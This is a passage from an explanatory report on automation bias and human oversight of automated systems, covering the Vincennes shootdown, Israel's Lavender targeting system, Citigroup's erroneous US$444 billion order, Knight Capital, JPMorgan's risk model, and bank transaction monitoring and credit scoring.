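Once the F-14 label had spread through the control room, it affected how the crew understood other evidence. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial airliner, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. The crew had airline schedules, but the flight had left 27 minutes late. The ship repeatedly called the aircraft on emergency frequencies but got no answer. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy to monitor the civilian frequency. Some warnings were also addressed to an "Iranian F-14", so an airline pilot would have had no reason to think they were meant for him.

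The second mistake concerned altitude. In the last minute or so, a sailor who coordinated tactical information repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, but the tapes showed that it climbed throughout. The table compares the recorded altitudes with what four crew members later remembered.

| Distance from the ship, in nautical miles | Altitude in the Aegis data, in feet | Altitude one crew member recalled, in feet |
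|---|---|---|
| 22 | 9,200 | 10,300 |
| 15 | 11,000 | 7,700 |
| 10 (first missile launched) | 12,950 | 7,800 |
| 8 (missile hit) | 13,500 | 7,000 |

Some of these memories may be of events after the shot. One sailor remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which investigators traced to 33 seconds after impact, when the wreck was falling. That explains the sailor's false memory, but not the reports of a descent before the captain fired.

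Fogarty offered two explanations for those reports. Navy medical staff who studied the crew suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new information to fit what they already believe. A sailor convinced that an F-14 was attacking would expect it to dive. The simpler explanation is that the sailor read out the aircraft's distance, which was falling, and either he or his listeners mistook it for the altitude. The investigation could not determine which was right.

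The captain fired on the strength of a colleague's report of the altitude, not a display. He had his own small readout but did not normally use it, because he thought his operators read theirs better. The officer advising him on air defence had the correct altitude on the console directly in front of him but passed on the false report without looking. That officer said afterwards that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable. Nobody with authority compared the report with the displayed altitude.

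The mistaken identity, however, arose when a sailor took a reading from his equipment at face value, without noticing that it came from somewhere else. The crew therefore trusted one machine reading too much and ignored another.

The display made the altitude mistake harder to catch. The large screens that the senior officers shared could not show altitude in real time. To tell whether the aircraft was climbing, a commander had to look away to a small readout and compare the altitude there with the previous reading from memory. Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens. He also wanted engineers to find a way for the IFF equipment to follow the selected aircraft automatically.

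His superiors disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, who led US Central Command, wrote that the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have settled the decision, because little time was left and many other signs seemed hostile.

The timeline gives each of them some support. Before the false reports reached him, the captain had announced that he meant to fire at 20 miles, which fits Crowe's view. But he held his fire at that range and did not decide to shoot until 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis system's data.

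Another American warship, USS Sides, was about 18 miles away and tracked the same aircraft. Its captain judged the aircraft to be no threat, partly because nobody had detected radar signals from it and because it would not pass close to his ship. Two of his crew took it for a pilgrimage flight. He was not in a gun battle, so the comparison is not entirely fair to the crew of the Vincennes, but it shows that the available data allowed another conclusion. The published timeline, which has parts blacked out, includes no message from Sides passing on this judgement.

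The inquiry's technical findings are strong because they rest on recorded data. Its judgements about blame deserve more caution because the US military was investigating itself, had no access to Iranian evidence such as the flight recorders, and recommended no discipline for anyone. Crist issued a letter of censure to the air-defence adviser, but the defence secretary withdrew it.

### Army and Navy habits

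The Patriot and Aegis systems have similar capabilities. In one mode, the crew identifies each radar contact by hand. In another, the computer identifies and ranks threats, and a person orders the shot. In the most automatic mode, the system fires without an order unless someone stops it. Kahn and colleagues compared how the two services that operate these systems used the modes, and argued that an organisation's rules and training can create automation bias even when the technology is similar.

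Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. Critics said the training emphasized rote drills at the expense of judgment, and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War gave crews another reason to trust it. In some of the 2003 incidents, the system was in the mode that required a human order to engage, but the crew treated the computer's classification as they would have in automatic mode, and someone ordered the engagement of a wrongly identified aircraft.

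The Navy left more of the identification to people. On an Aegis ship, several trained sailors helped identify a contact, and they could do it by hand even when the system was in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that IFF equipment might not be working properly and advised having as many aircraft as possible look at a contact that did not reply.

The comparison supports the idea that training affects reliance, but it doesn't show how large the effect is. Patriot crews often faced ballistic missiles, which leave very little time, so the Army had a good reason to prefer automatic operation. The manual also appeared three years after the Vincennes shootdown, so we can't learn from it how that crew had been taught. It also advised crews short of time to assume that a contact without a correct IFF reply was an enemy, so a Navy crew following it might well have fired at the Tornado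 too.

There is little evidence for Kahn and colleagues' view that the Vincennes is an example of bias against automation. The officers do not seem to have distrusted Aegis. They were busy and took their information from each other. According to Crowe's comments in 1988, Aegis was never meant to identify types of aircraft, although Kahn and colleagues claim it identified this one as civilian. The system recorded a climbing aircraft with a Mode III code, and a person had to work out that this was probably an airliner.

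### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel's military has used at least two target-recommendation systems in Gaza. The Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets. Lavender marks people as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, according to Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call.

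Abraham interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and been involved with these systems. They said that Lavender had learned the characteristics of known militants from surveillance data and gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak early in the war, it had marked about 37,000 people. The military set the minimum score for the list, and lowering it added more names and presumably more mistakes.

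The officers said the military checked a sample of several hundred marked people by hand and found that Lavender had identified the affiliation of about 90% correctly. The military then allowed officers to use the lists widely. Some described spending about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They said they did not have to examine the raw intelligence behind the marking.

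The Israeli military denied this account, telling The Guardian that it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people the military could attack. It said its rules require analysts to independently examine each target and check that a strike would comply with international law.

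Some later evidence casts doubt on the denial of any predictive system. The Guardian found a recording of a 2023 lecture in which an Israeli intelligence officer described using machine learning to find unknown members of a militant group based on known members. He said that people made the decisions. The New York Times, which interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, reported in December 2024 that Israel had quickly used up much of its prewar list of vetted targets and turned to an unproven AI-based method of finding new ones.

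These reports support the claim that the military used AI to find targets on a large scale, but they do not confirm the 20-second reviews or the 10% error rate. On those points, the two accounts partly address different things, since the military described what its rules required and Abraham's sources described what they said officers did. Records of how long each review took and which intelligence files the reviewer opened could settle much of the dispute.

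The figures are disputed, but if officers spent 20 seconds on each of 37,000 people, the checks would have taken about 206 hours in total, or about five 40-hour weeks for one person. If 10% of the markings were wrong, the list would include 3,700 people without the affiliation that Lavender gave them.

Neither result is a count of deaths. The military did not necessarily review or attack everyone on the list, and the error rate from one sample may not apply to lists made with another threshold. The 90% figure measured affiliation with an armed group, and some affiliated people may not be lawful targets under the laws of war.

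If checking each person on the list took 30 minutes, the time assumed for each target in the Minab illustration, 50 analysts working ten hours a day would need 37 days to check everyone. The obstacle would again be the pace of strikes that commanders wanted.

### What can a reviewer establish in seconds?

In 20 seconds, an officer can confirm from a voice or picture that a named target is a man. This catches cases where the system has marked a woman, perhaps because she now has a militant's old phone. It doesn't catch cases where the system has confused a man with someone else, since he passes the check as easily as a real militant does.

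If a reviewer is just as likely to approve a wrong marking as a right one, a list that was 10% wrong before the review is still 10% wrong afterwards, even if the reviewer rejects half the names. If reviewers could instead reject half of the 3,700 wrong markings and keep all the right ones, the approved list would have 35,150 names, of which 1,850, or about 5%, would be wrong. To do that, they would need evidence that differs between right and wrong markings.

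A few seconds can be enough to check a target when the question is narrow and independent evidence is already on the screen. The adviser on the Vincennes could have caught the false report of a descent by looking twice at the altitude on his own console, which came from radar and the aircraft's own altitude signal instead of a colleague's report. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute, but they could not tell from the symbol and the missing IFF reply whether the target was a missile or a friendly aircraft with a fault, so they needed to call someone with a better view of the sky.

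It therefore matters a great deal what happens when the reviewer cannot tell whether the machine's classification is correct. The Patriot crew believed that a missile would hit them within about a minute, so their doctrine gave them good reason to fire, and they did. An officer reviewing a name for a strike on someone's home is rarely in that position. Waiting another hour may mean losing track of a real militant who later attacks, which is a serious risk, but it gives the officer time to open the file and look for evidence that the system did not use.

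## Why did controls on trading systems and risk models fail?

A trader who is unsure about an order can usually wait a minute before sending it, with little harm. On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup Global Markets Limited, the bank's London trading firm, meant to sell US$58 million of European shares but created an order for US$444 billion. The firm's software showed 711 warnings in a single window, and the trader dismissed every one that could be dismissed. The firm sold US$1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the rest.

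The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) reconstruct the morning in detail, giving some times to the second. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) oversees the financial soundness of large British firms. Citigroup settled with both regulators, so no tribunal tested their findings, but the two accounts agree on nearly everything.

The warnings came from fixed rules, such as a maximum value for one order, and the system did not learn from data. It supported the trader's decision only by checking the order, and gave no advice on whether to sell.

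### How US$58 million became US$444 billion

A client wanted to sell futures on a global share index. To offset part of the firm's risk from this trade, the trader planned to sell a basket of European shares. The tool that could have worked out the basket's contents was unavailable, so at 08:54 the trader entered the basket directly into the desk's order system, PTE.

PTE accepted the size of a basket either as a sum of money or as a number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units. One unit cost US$7,684.40, so the basket was worth roughly

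58,000,000 × US$7,684.40 = US$446 billion

which is close to the US$444 billion that the regulators give.

The trader checked the total in the field meant for this purpose, which multiplied the number of units by the previous day's closing price. PTE took that price from an outside data feed. The feed was down, and the software replaced the missing price with −1, so the field showed −58,000,000, which looked like the number the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the true total, but the trader did not check them.

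PTE had no price, but the trader saw the number they had just typed, with a minus sign in front of it, and took it as confirmation. A blank field or an error message would have told them that the price was missing. Unlike the adviser on the Vincennes, who had failed to look at the correct altitude on his console, the trader did check the screen, but the field they looked at could not reveal the mistake.

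### One pop-up with 711 messages

At 08:56 a pop-up listed the 711 messages, with 65 hard blocks mixed in among 646 soft ones. Only the first 18 messages were visible, and reading them all would have meant going through 40 screens. Below the list, the trader could choose "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all". The software did not require anyone to scroll down first, and the trader chose the override without reading the whole list.

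Most of the soft blocks concerned orders for individual shares that exceeded US$50 million or 30% of the share's average daily trading volume. Another soft block applied to baskets worth more than US$100 million. Its warning was the most useful of the 711 messages, but the PRA found that it was at the bottom of the list. Instead of the total, it displayed a statement that the system could not find the value because it lacked market data. The missing price had disabled both the value field and the figure in this warning, so a manager who counted them as separate safeguards would have overestimated the protection they gave.

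The hundreds of warnings about size were a sign that something was wrong, because the intended US$58 million basket, spread over 349 stocks, averaged about US$166,000 per stock, far below the US$50 million limit. But traders were used to the pop-up. In November 2020 a trader on the desk had closed one that warned of a real problem with price limits, and explained that traders often received it because of issues with market data and limit prices. This suggests alert fatigue, although the regulators do not say what share of earlier warnings were false.

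Alert fatigue caused by a long list cannot explain the whole failure, because the FCA describes a second, much shorter pop-up. This "Final Trade Confirmation" showed 291 orders with a total value of about US$196 billion, which was correct for the orders that remained and about 3,400 times what the trader intended. The trader clicked "OK". A shorter first list would have been an improvement, but the trader went ahead even when shown a single correct total. The trader may have treated the confirmation as a formality after an earlier value check seemed to come out right.

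### What the hard blocks stopped

The hard blocks worked as designed, cancelling any order in a single stock above US$2 billion or 200 million shares. This removed more than half of the basket's value. The table shows the basket's path through the firm's systems, using the FCA's figures.

| Stage | Orders | Value, in billions of US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Basket in PTE | 349 | 444 |
| Cancelled by PTE's hard blocks | 58 | 248 |
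| Sent to CitiSmart, the electronic trading system | 291 | 196 |
| Refused by CitiSmart on arrival | 7 | 7 |
| Accepted for sale by an algorithm | 284 | 189 |
| Suspended by CitiSmart during the sale | 242 | 163 |
| Never suspended | 42 | 24.6 |

The PRA and the FCA both say that US$196 billion of orders were sent onward for execution. According to the FCA, US$189 billion of this reached the selling algorithm, because CitiSmart refused seven orders over missing data and closed markets. An FCA press release counts those seven among the orders that controls blocked, bringing the total blocked to US$255 billion.

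The trader had chosen an algorithm that sells in small slices over the day, which limited the damage. Selling everything at once could have moved prices much further in the first minute.

PTE in London had no hard block on the total value of a basket, although Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had one since May 2013, set at US$4 billion by the time of the error. The FCA concluded that this block would have cancelled the whole basket. A hard block on orders above 95% of a share's average daily volume would have done the same, and the firm already used one for orders that took another route to the market.

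Another control was too loose. CitiSmart suspended sales of a share once the share's price had moved by a set percentage since the order arrived. Staff had raised this threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it for the next two years. On the day of the error, the control suspended only eight orders.

The firm fixed these controls within two weeks. It lowered the hard limit for a single share from US$2 billion to US$250 million on 5 May and restored the 5% threshold a day later. On 13 May it added the two missing hard blocks, with the limit on a basket's total value set at US$4 billion, as in New York.

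That limit is still about 69 times the value of the basket that the trader intended. A hard block has to be higher than the largest order that the desk might legitimately place, so it catches extreme errors and lets smaller ones through. If a trader turned US$58 million into US$3 billion, the block on the total would not react, and the firm would depend on its other limits and on someone reading the soft warnings. (A later section covers the evidence on how to design better warnings.)

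### Two teams with partial information

Two teams should have noticed the order while it was executing. The first, the Algorithmic Service Desk, monitored orders from the firm's own traders. One of its posts had been unfilled for a year despite the firm's efforts, and its remaining cover was on leave that morning. At 08:48, eight minutes before the first pop-up, it handed responsibility to a desk that normally looked after orders from outside clients.

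At 08:56:40 the covering desk began to receive alerts, one for each order above US$25 million, and 284 arrived in six seconds. They were for information only and did not stop any orders. According to the PRA, the display made clear that they all came from one desk and one trader. The covering employee did not escalate them.

An index of European shares outside the UK dropped just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. The covering desk was busy with clients asking what was happening, and it phoned other trading desks and read news wires to find the cause. It already had the relevant alerts, but its staff did not connect them with the fall. The handover had made them responsible, but they did not usually monitor suspensions of the firm's own orders and lacked experience that would have helped them interpret the alerts.

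The second team watched for disorderly markets across the whole firm. Its software took in only a selection of alerts from the trading systems, so the team saw just eight of that day's 234 alerts about suspended orders. The number of alerts was the best evidence that something was wrong, and the filter hid it. Filtering is a common remedy for alert fatigue, and it works well when each alert is a separate event of little importance. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. It got no reply and followed up four hours later.

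The trader found the error partly by luck, after opening a screen at 09:07 to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. The screen showed the desk's overall exposure to the market, which the trader expected to be about US$1.1 billion "long", meaning that the desk would gain if prices rose. Instead it was US$800 million "short", and the short position was growing quickly, mostly in European shares. The missing price did not hide the error here, because this screen showed the position the firm was actually building up. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 09:10:30, about 15 minutes after entering it.

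The firm lost US$48 million. The PRA fined it £33.9 million and the FCA £27.8 million, both after a 30% discount for settling.

### What Citigroup knew before the error

Much of the PRA's criticism concerns earlier warnings about the controls. In August 2020 Citigroup's internal auditors reported that nobody in the region was monitoring whether traders' overrides of soft blocks in PTE were appropriate. Regular reviews could have shown how often traders dismissed the pop-up and which rules caused most of the needless messages.

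Traders could also raise some limits themselves, so those limits offered little more protection than a soft block. Between January 2020 and February 2021, equity derivatives traders made about 985 changes to a maximum-value limit in a system that quotes prices to clients, including 31 increases. They made these changes without the required approval, which they did not know they needed.

In January 2021 the business asked its technology team to switch off checks that duplicated ones elsewhere. Because of a software bug, this also disabled the control against repeated orders. In May the firm's system began generating about 600 orders a second for one share, and produced more than a million before an IT team stopped it. The firm's own monitors received no notification because the disabled control should have sent it. An outside exchange noticed the problem.

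The PRA acknowledged that Citigroup had corrected a significant majority of the problems that its auditors and compliance staff had found between 2018 and 2022. In November 2020, auditors judged that the key automated checks in electronic execution, and the monitoring of their alerts, were working effectively. But the PRA found that the firm tested its systems one at a time, without following an order through all of them. Such tests can confirm that PTE sends an order correctly and CitiSmart executes it correctly, without revealing that an order of US$196 billion can pass from one to the other.

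### Knight Capital's 97 emails

The first warnings at Knight Capital, an American brokerage, arrived as ordinary emails, whereas the people responsible for alerts at Citigroup had them on a monitoring screen. Knight's order-routing software sent orders to the market without human approval, so people only supervised it. The software followed written rules and did not learn from data. The account below comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings.

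The router split each customer's order into smaller ones. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the router's servers to prepare for a New York Stock Exchange programme that started on 1 August, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second person checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

The eighth server still held code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code used the same on-off setting that had once activated Power Peg, so orders for the new programme switched the old code on. Power Peg originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete. After programmers moved the counter to another part of the software in 2005, without retesting Power Peg, the old code no longer stopped when an order was complete.

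From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, a Knight system sent 97 emails to a group of staff. The emails named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 9:30, so staff had almost an hour and a half to find the cause, but nobody acted on the emails. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

The SEC found that Knight could have prevented the losses if it had included these emails in its system monitoring. That is plausible, but someone would also have had to understand them. The message referred to a function that Knight had abandoned nine years earlier, and the word "disabled" sounds reassuring. An engineer unfamiliar with the old code could easily have dismissed the message as harmless.

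After the market opened, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in about 45 minutes. Senior staff saw a large position growing in an account that was supposed to hold no more than US$2 million. Their monitoring tool did not display that limit or sound an alarm when the account exceeded it, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The tool was also not connected to the software that sent orders, so orders kept going out after the account exceeded its limit.

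Staff tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and the old code began to run on those servers too. Knight had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Disconnecting the router before investigating would have interrupted service to customers, but it would have limited a loss that eventually exceeded US$460 million. Knight also paid a US$12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first case under a rule on brokers' access to markets.

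Knight had a smaller accident in October 2011, when a desk used test data for live price quotes and lost nearly US$7.5 million. The firm changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist. It did not consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders, and the SEC criticised the response as too narrow.

### JPMorgan's new risk model

JPMorgan Chase's losses in 2012 built up over months, so staff had far more time to question the numbers. The bank's Chief Investment Office held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. According to the SEC, the bank disclosed on 10 May 2012 that the portfolio had lost about US$2 billion since the start of the quarter. The portfolio eventually lost about US$6 billion.

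Managers judged the portfolio's risk partly by its value at risk, an estimate of the loss it should exceed only rarely, such as on one trading day in 20. In early 2012 the office adopted a new statistical model for this figure, which ran partly in spreadsheets and used no machine learning.

Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reports that an error in one spreadsheet formula lowered the estimate. The formula was meant to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the change of 10 is 9.5% of the average (105) but only 4.8% of the sum (210). The error therefore halved every change the formula calculated, making the market look calmer than it was.

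Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, a summary of the US Senate's investigation, states that the new model cut the calculated risk by 50% overnight. The formula may not explain the whole drop, because the bank had replaced the entire model and halving one input does not necessarily halve the result. The bank's positions had not fallen to match, so someone should have compared the two models before relying on the new one. The trade magazine CFO reports that a risk committee approved the new model.

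Measures other than the model showed trouble, and staff reported the portfolio's many breaches of its risk limits to managers. An opinion piece by Common Dreams (2013) quotes the Senate investigators' finding that the breaches were "largely ignored or ended by raising the relevant risk limit". Traders, analysts and even risk staff often argued that the measures were inaccurate and proposed changes that would lower the reported risk.

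A secondary summary by Insider Monkey gives two examples. By February, one group of measures had reached about 270% of the permitted level, and the head of the office agreed to raise the limit, which she called old and outdated. Another model estimated that losses could reach US$6.3 billion. A risk manager dismissed this figure as "garbage", but it was close to the actual loss. One good forecast does not prove that the model was generally reliable.

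At JPMorgan, doubts about risk measures consistently favoured the traders. Staff attacked measures that showed high risk, while a new model that showed low risk passed review with an error in it. Questioning a measure or raising a limit can be justified, because some limits are outdated and models do produce absurd numbers. But an even-handed reviewer would have asked for as much evidence to accept the lower figure as to reject the higher one.

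Few people were well placed to insist on that. According to CFO, the bank's own task force found that some risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge the office. Its new chief risk officer was still learning the job while the traders built up their positions. In its *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), JPMorgan Chase called the office's judgment and escalation in the first quarter poor, and said that scrutiny had not kept pace with the portfolio's growing complexity.

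### Two Sigma's altered models

An employee at Two Sigma, a New York investment adviser that relies heavily on statistical models of market data, changed the parameters of investment models without the firm detecting it. Parameters are the numbers that determine, for example, how strongly a model responds to a signal. According to the SEC (2025), other employees had recognised vulnerabilities in some of the firm's models by March 2019, but the firm did not reasonably address them.

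An altered model is hard to detect from its output, because the forecasts still arrive in the usual format and the person who receives them has no reason to suspect that a colleague changed a number several steps earlier. Poor returns may eventually raise suspicion, but good models also produce poor returns in some months.

Two Sigma repaid US$165 million to affected funds and accounts during the investigation and agreed to pay US$90 million in penalties. The settlement also covered a separate breach of the rule that protects whistleblowers, so the penalties were not for the model failure alone.

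### Would a stricter limit have helped?

A hard limit would have stopped Citigroup's order before it reached the market. A limit on total exposure would also have cut Knight's losses short, if the firm had connected it to the software that sent orders. Both errors were enormous and the software could measure them correctly, so stopping them depended little on anyone understanding the cause.

At JPMorgan, a limit based on the new model would have been much less useful. If a model halves the calculated risk, a portfolio can grow to roughly twice its former size before it reaches the same limit. Making the limit automatic would not have corrected the number that it used. The bank needed someone outside the investment office to test the model against actual losses, with enough authority to keep the old limits in force until the test was complete. (US guidance on model risk, discussed in a later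 section, asks banks for independent review of this kind.)

A size limit would probably have missed the changes at Two Sigma too, since a wrongly adjusted model can produce trades of normal size. The firm could instead have required a second person to approve every parameter change. It could also have had software regularly compare the values in use with the approved ones, which requires no judgment about markets.

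Reading warnings more carefully would have helped most at Knight, where nobody had the job of reading the emails. Citigroup had assigned someone to its alerts, but that person normally did different work and was on the phone with frightened clients. At JPMorgan, managers received the reports of limit breaches and still allowed the portfolio to continue, so more reports would have achieved little.

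## What happens when bank staff review credit scores and crime alerts?

The warnings at Citigroup and Knight Capital concerned the firms' own trades. Banks also use software to check their customers' payments for signs of crime, a practice called transaction monitoring. Most of the alerts are about customers who have done nothing wrong.

An alert can come from a learned model or from a written rule, which banks call a scenario. One scenario might flag cash that is deposited into an account in one region and withdrawn from a machine in another soon afterwards. An analyst checks the customer's history and either closes the alert or passes it to an investigator.

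American banks must report transactions of $5,000 or more if they have reason to suspect that the money comes from illegal activity or that the transaction has no lawful purpose, so the investigator does not need proof of a crime. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, generally within 30 days. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), which concerns TD Bank, sets out these rules.

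### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 transactions, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are criminal. Its software detects 90% of the criminal ones and wrongly flags 5% of the lawful ones. These figures are invented, but they show the problem:

true alerts = 1,000 × 90% = 900

false alerts = 999,000 × 5% = 49,950

precision = 900 ÷ (900 + 49,950) = 1.8%

Reviewing the 50,850 alerts at ten minutes each takes 8,475 hours, about a year's work for five people. The software also misses 100 crimes.

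The software correctly clears 95% of lawful transactions, but there are 999 lawful transactions for every criminal one, so most of its alerts are false. For half of its alerts to be correct, it could flag only about 0.09% of lawful transactions. An analyst who closed every alert without reading it would be right 98.2% of the time and would catch nobody, so a manager learns very little from how often an analyst's decisions are correct.

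The bank can reduce the work by raising the threshold for an alert. In the table, going from the medium to the high threshold cuts the share of lawful transactions flagged from 1% to 0.2%, but it also cuts the share of crimes detected from 70% to 50%.

| Threshold | Crimes detected | Crimes missed | False alerts | Precision | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 900 | 100 | 49,950 | 1.8% | 8,475 |
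| Medium | 700 | 300 | 9,990 | 6.5% | 1,782 |
| High | 500 | 500 | 1,998 | 20.0% | 416 |

Each step leaves another 200 crimes undetected. The first saves about 33 hours of review per extra crime missed, and the second saves only about 7. Whether either step is worthwhile depends on how serious the crimes are and what else the analysts could do with the time.

A real bank can count its alerts and the hours staff spend reviewing them, but it can't directly count the crimes it missed. To estimate that number, it has to review a sample of the transactions that raised no alert.

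Precision, the share of alerts that point to real crime, is hard to measure because a bank often never learns whether a customer it reported was guilty. It can instead measure the share of alerts that lead to a report, but this depends on its own analysts. If they are rushed and close good alerts, the detection rule looks worse than it is, and the bank may respond by raising the alert threshold. A model trained on the analysts' past decisions will likewise learn to ignore the kinds of crime they wrongly dismissed.

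### TD Bank's unmonitored payments

From January 2018 to April 2024, TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States by assets, did not monitor 92% of its transaction volume, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* ASIS International's *TD Bank Pled Guilty* puts the value of those transactions at about $18.3 trillion. Its monitoring system excluded most cheques and all domestic ACH payments, a type of electronic transfer that includes salaries and automatic bill payments.

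In October 2024, TD Bank agreed to pay $3.1 billion to the Department of Justice, FinCEN and two banking regulators (ABA Banking Journal, *TD Bank agrees to pay $3.1 billion to resolve AML allegations*, 2024). The bank admitted the facts in its plea agreements with the Department of Justice, but neither admitted nor denied the rest of FinCEN's findings, which are the source of most of the details below.

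The system ran on written scenarios, and the bank had too few staff to review even the alerts they produced. In 2018 the bank had a backlog of more than 70,000 alerts. When a senior executive raised concerns about resources the next year, the global head of anti-money-laundering replied in part with a plan to "identify opportunities to scale back review or investigative rigor".

The shortage of staff also affected what the software looked for. In 2018 internal auditors found that some countries the bank considered high-risk were missing from the relevant scenarios. Managers then approved only changes that would not increase the number of false alerts. Staff could therefore remove a country that was no longer high-risk, but could not add a new one. A later review of the cash machine scenarios found that including every high-risk country would increase monthly alerts by more than 250%.

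Some scenarios were very unlikely to raise an alert about the payments they covered. The bank monitored Zelle, a service for payments between individuals, with a scenario meant for much larger transfers. It raised an alert when an account received at least $10,000 in five business days. Zelle had a limit of $2,500 a day and $10,000 over 30 days, so a single sender could trigger the alert only by sending the full 30-day limit within five business days.

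FinCEN also found that when the bank adjusted its thresholds early in the period, it focused on reducing false alerts and gave little attention to missed crimes. A 2017 review of the system recommended that the bank consider both.

Reducing false alerts was not a mistake in itself, because many new alerts would have made good ones wait longer for review by the same staff. But the bank could have hired more people much earlier. It nearly doubled its anti-money-laundering staff in the six months to May 2024, once it was under investigation.

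Employees sometimes noticed suspicious activity that the software missed. In 2021 an employee filled in a form about an unusual transaction, and the analyst who investigated found a group of accounts with strong signs of human trafficking. No automated alert had flagged this activity.

Branch staff also reported two members of a network that moved more than $400 million through the bank. A manager told them to stop sending reports about the pair for six months because an investigation was already under way. In that and similar cases, some staff concluded that the activity must be acceptable. The reports were valuable because staff had seen the customers carrying in the cash, but the bank discouraged further reports. Branch staff were not always reliable, however. The network's leader regularly gave them gift cards, and they left his name off more than 100 reports of large cash transactions.

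Even a correct decision by an analyst could have little effect. From 2018 to 2021, customers received more than $5 billion between the time staff asked to close their accounts and the time the accounts were closed. Until about the summer of 2019, a single employee reviewed the requests to close personal accounts.

### Starling's missing names

Starling, a British bank that operates through a phone app, used sanctions screening software to compare customers' names with a government list of people whose assets banks must freeze. From July 2017, a wrong setting meant that the software compared individual customers only with listed people who had British citizenship or residency, who made up 39 of the 3,088 people on the list (about 1.3%). The FCA describes this as a configuration fault, and nothing in its account suggests that a learned model was involved.

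Starling's system raised no sanctions alerts about individual customers from 1 July 2022 to 30 January 2023, and nobody noticed during that time. The bank had no regular reports on the number of alerts and no record of ever testing the settings. A simple test would have been to enter the name of a sanctioned person living abroad and see whether an alert appeared.

After correcting the setting, Starling screened all 3.5 million customers again and got about 48,000 alerts. The FCA does not say how many were correct, but probably very few were, since it reports only that "at least one" sanctioned person had opened an account. A separate check of nearly four million past payments produced 795,712 alerts, about one for every five payments. At ten minutes per alert, reviewing them would take more than 130,000 hours. Starling found potential sanctions breaches through that check and reported them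 to the authorities.

The bank had an earlier chance to find the gap. In March 2021 the FCA wrote that Starling screened customers only against sanctioned people known to live in Britain or have links to it, and told the bank to consider whether this was enough. Starling's own review found the gap almost two years later.

Starling also agreed in September 2021 not to open accounts for high-risk customers while it improved its controls, but then opened 54,359 such accounts. The engineers who had to change the software did not know about the restriction. Staff had rightly removed 294 customers over concerns about financial crime, but a control that had not updated correctly let them open new accounts. The FCA fined the bank £29 million after a 30% discount for settling.

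At both banks, many of the most serious failures happened before an analyst had anything to review. Better analyst training would not have caught payments that the software never checked. A sudden fall in the number of alerts can mean that the system has improved or that it has stopped working, and nobody at Starling was checking which. Starling now tracks the number of alerts, and it screens its customers every day instead of every 14 days. Outside testers judged its customer screening effective in November 2023.

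### When a credit score is already the decision

An analyst who trusts every crime alert will usually be wrong. Following every credit score may be right most of the time, so it is harder to tell whether a loan officer who does so is making a decision at all. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". Lenders and scoring companies could argue that the rule did not apply to a score because someone at the bank had the final say.

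The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered this argument in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to banks and other firms. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the company what data it held on her. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in general terms, but refused to explain how much weight it gave to each factor, calling this a trade secret. It also said its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

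In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU set out three conditions for Article 22 to apply: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The court held that calculating a credit score could itself be the decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse consumers' loan applications.

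The judges were also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank made a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty under this rule to explain its calculation. The bank might have that duty but could not fulfil it, because it generally does not know how SCHUFA reached the score.

A score of this kind is now unlawful in the EU unless one of three exceptions applies. The decision must be necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards must authorise it, or the person must explicitly consent. Where a company relies on the contract or on consent, the person can also ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the result. (A later section covers the separate duties in the EU's AI Act.)

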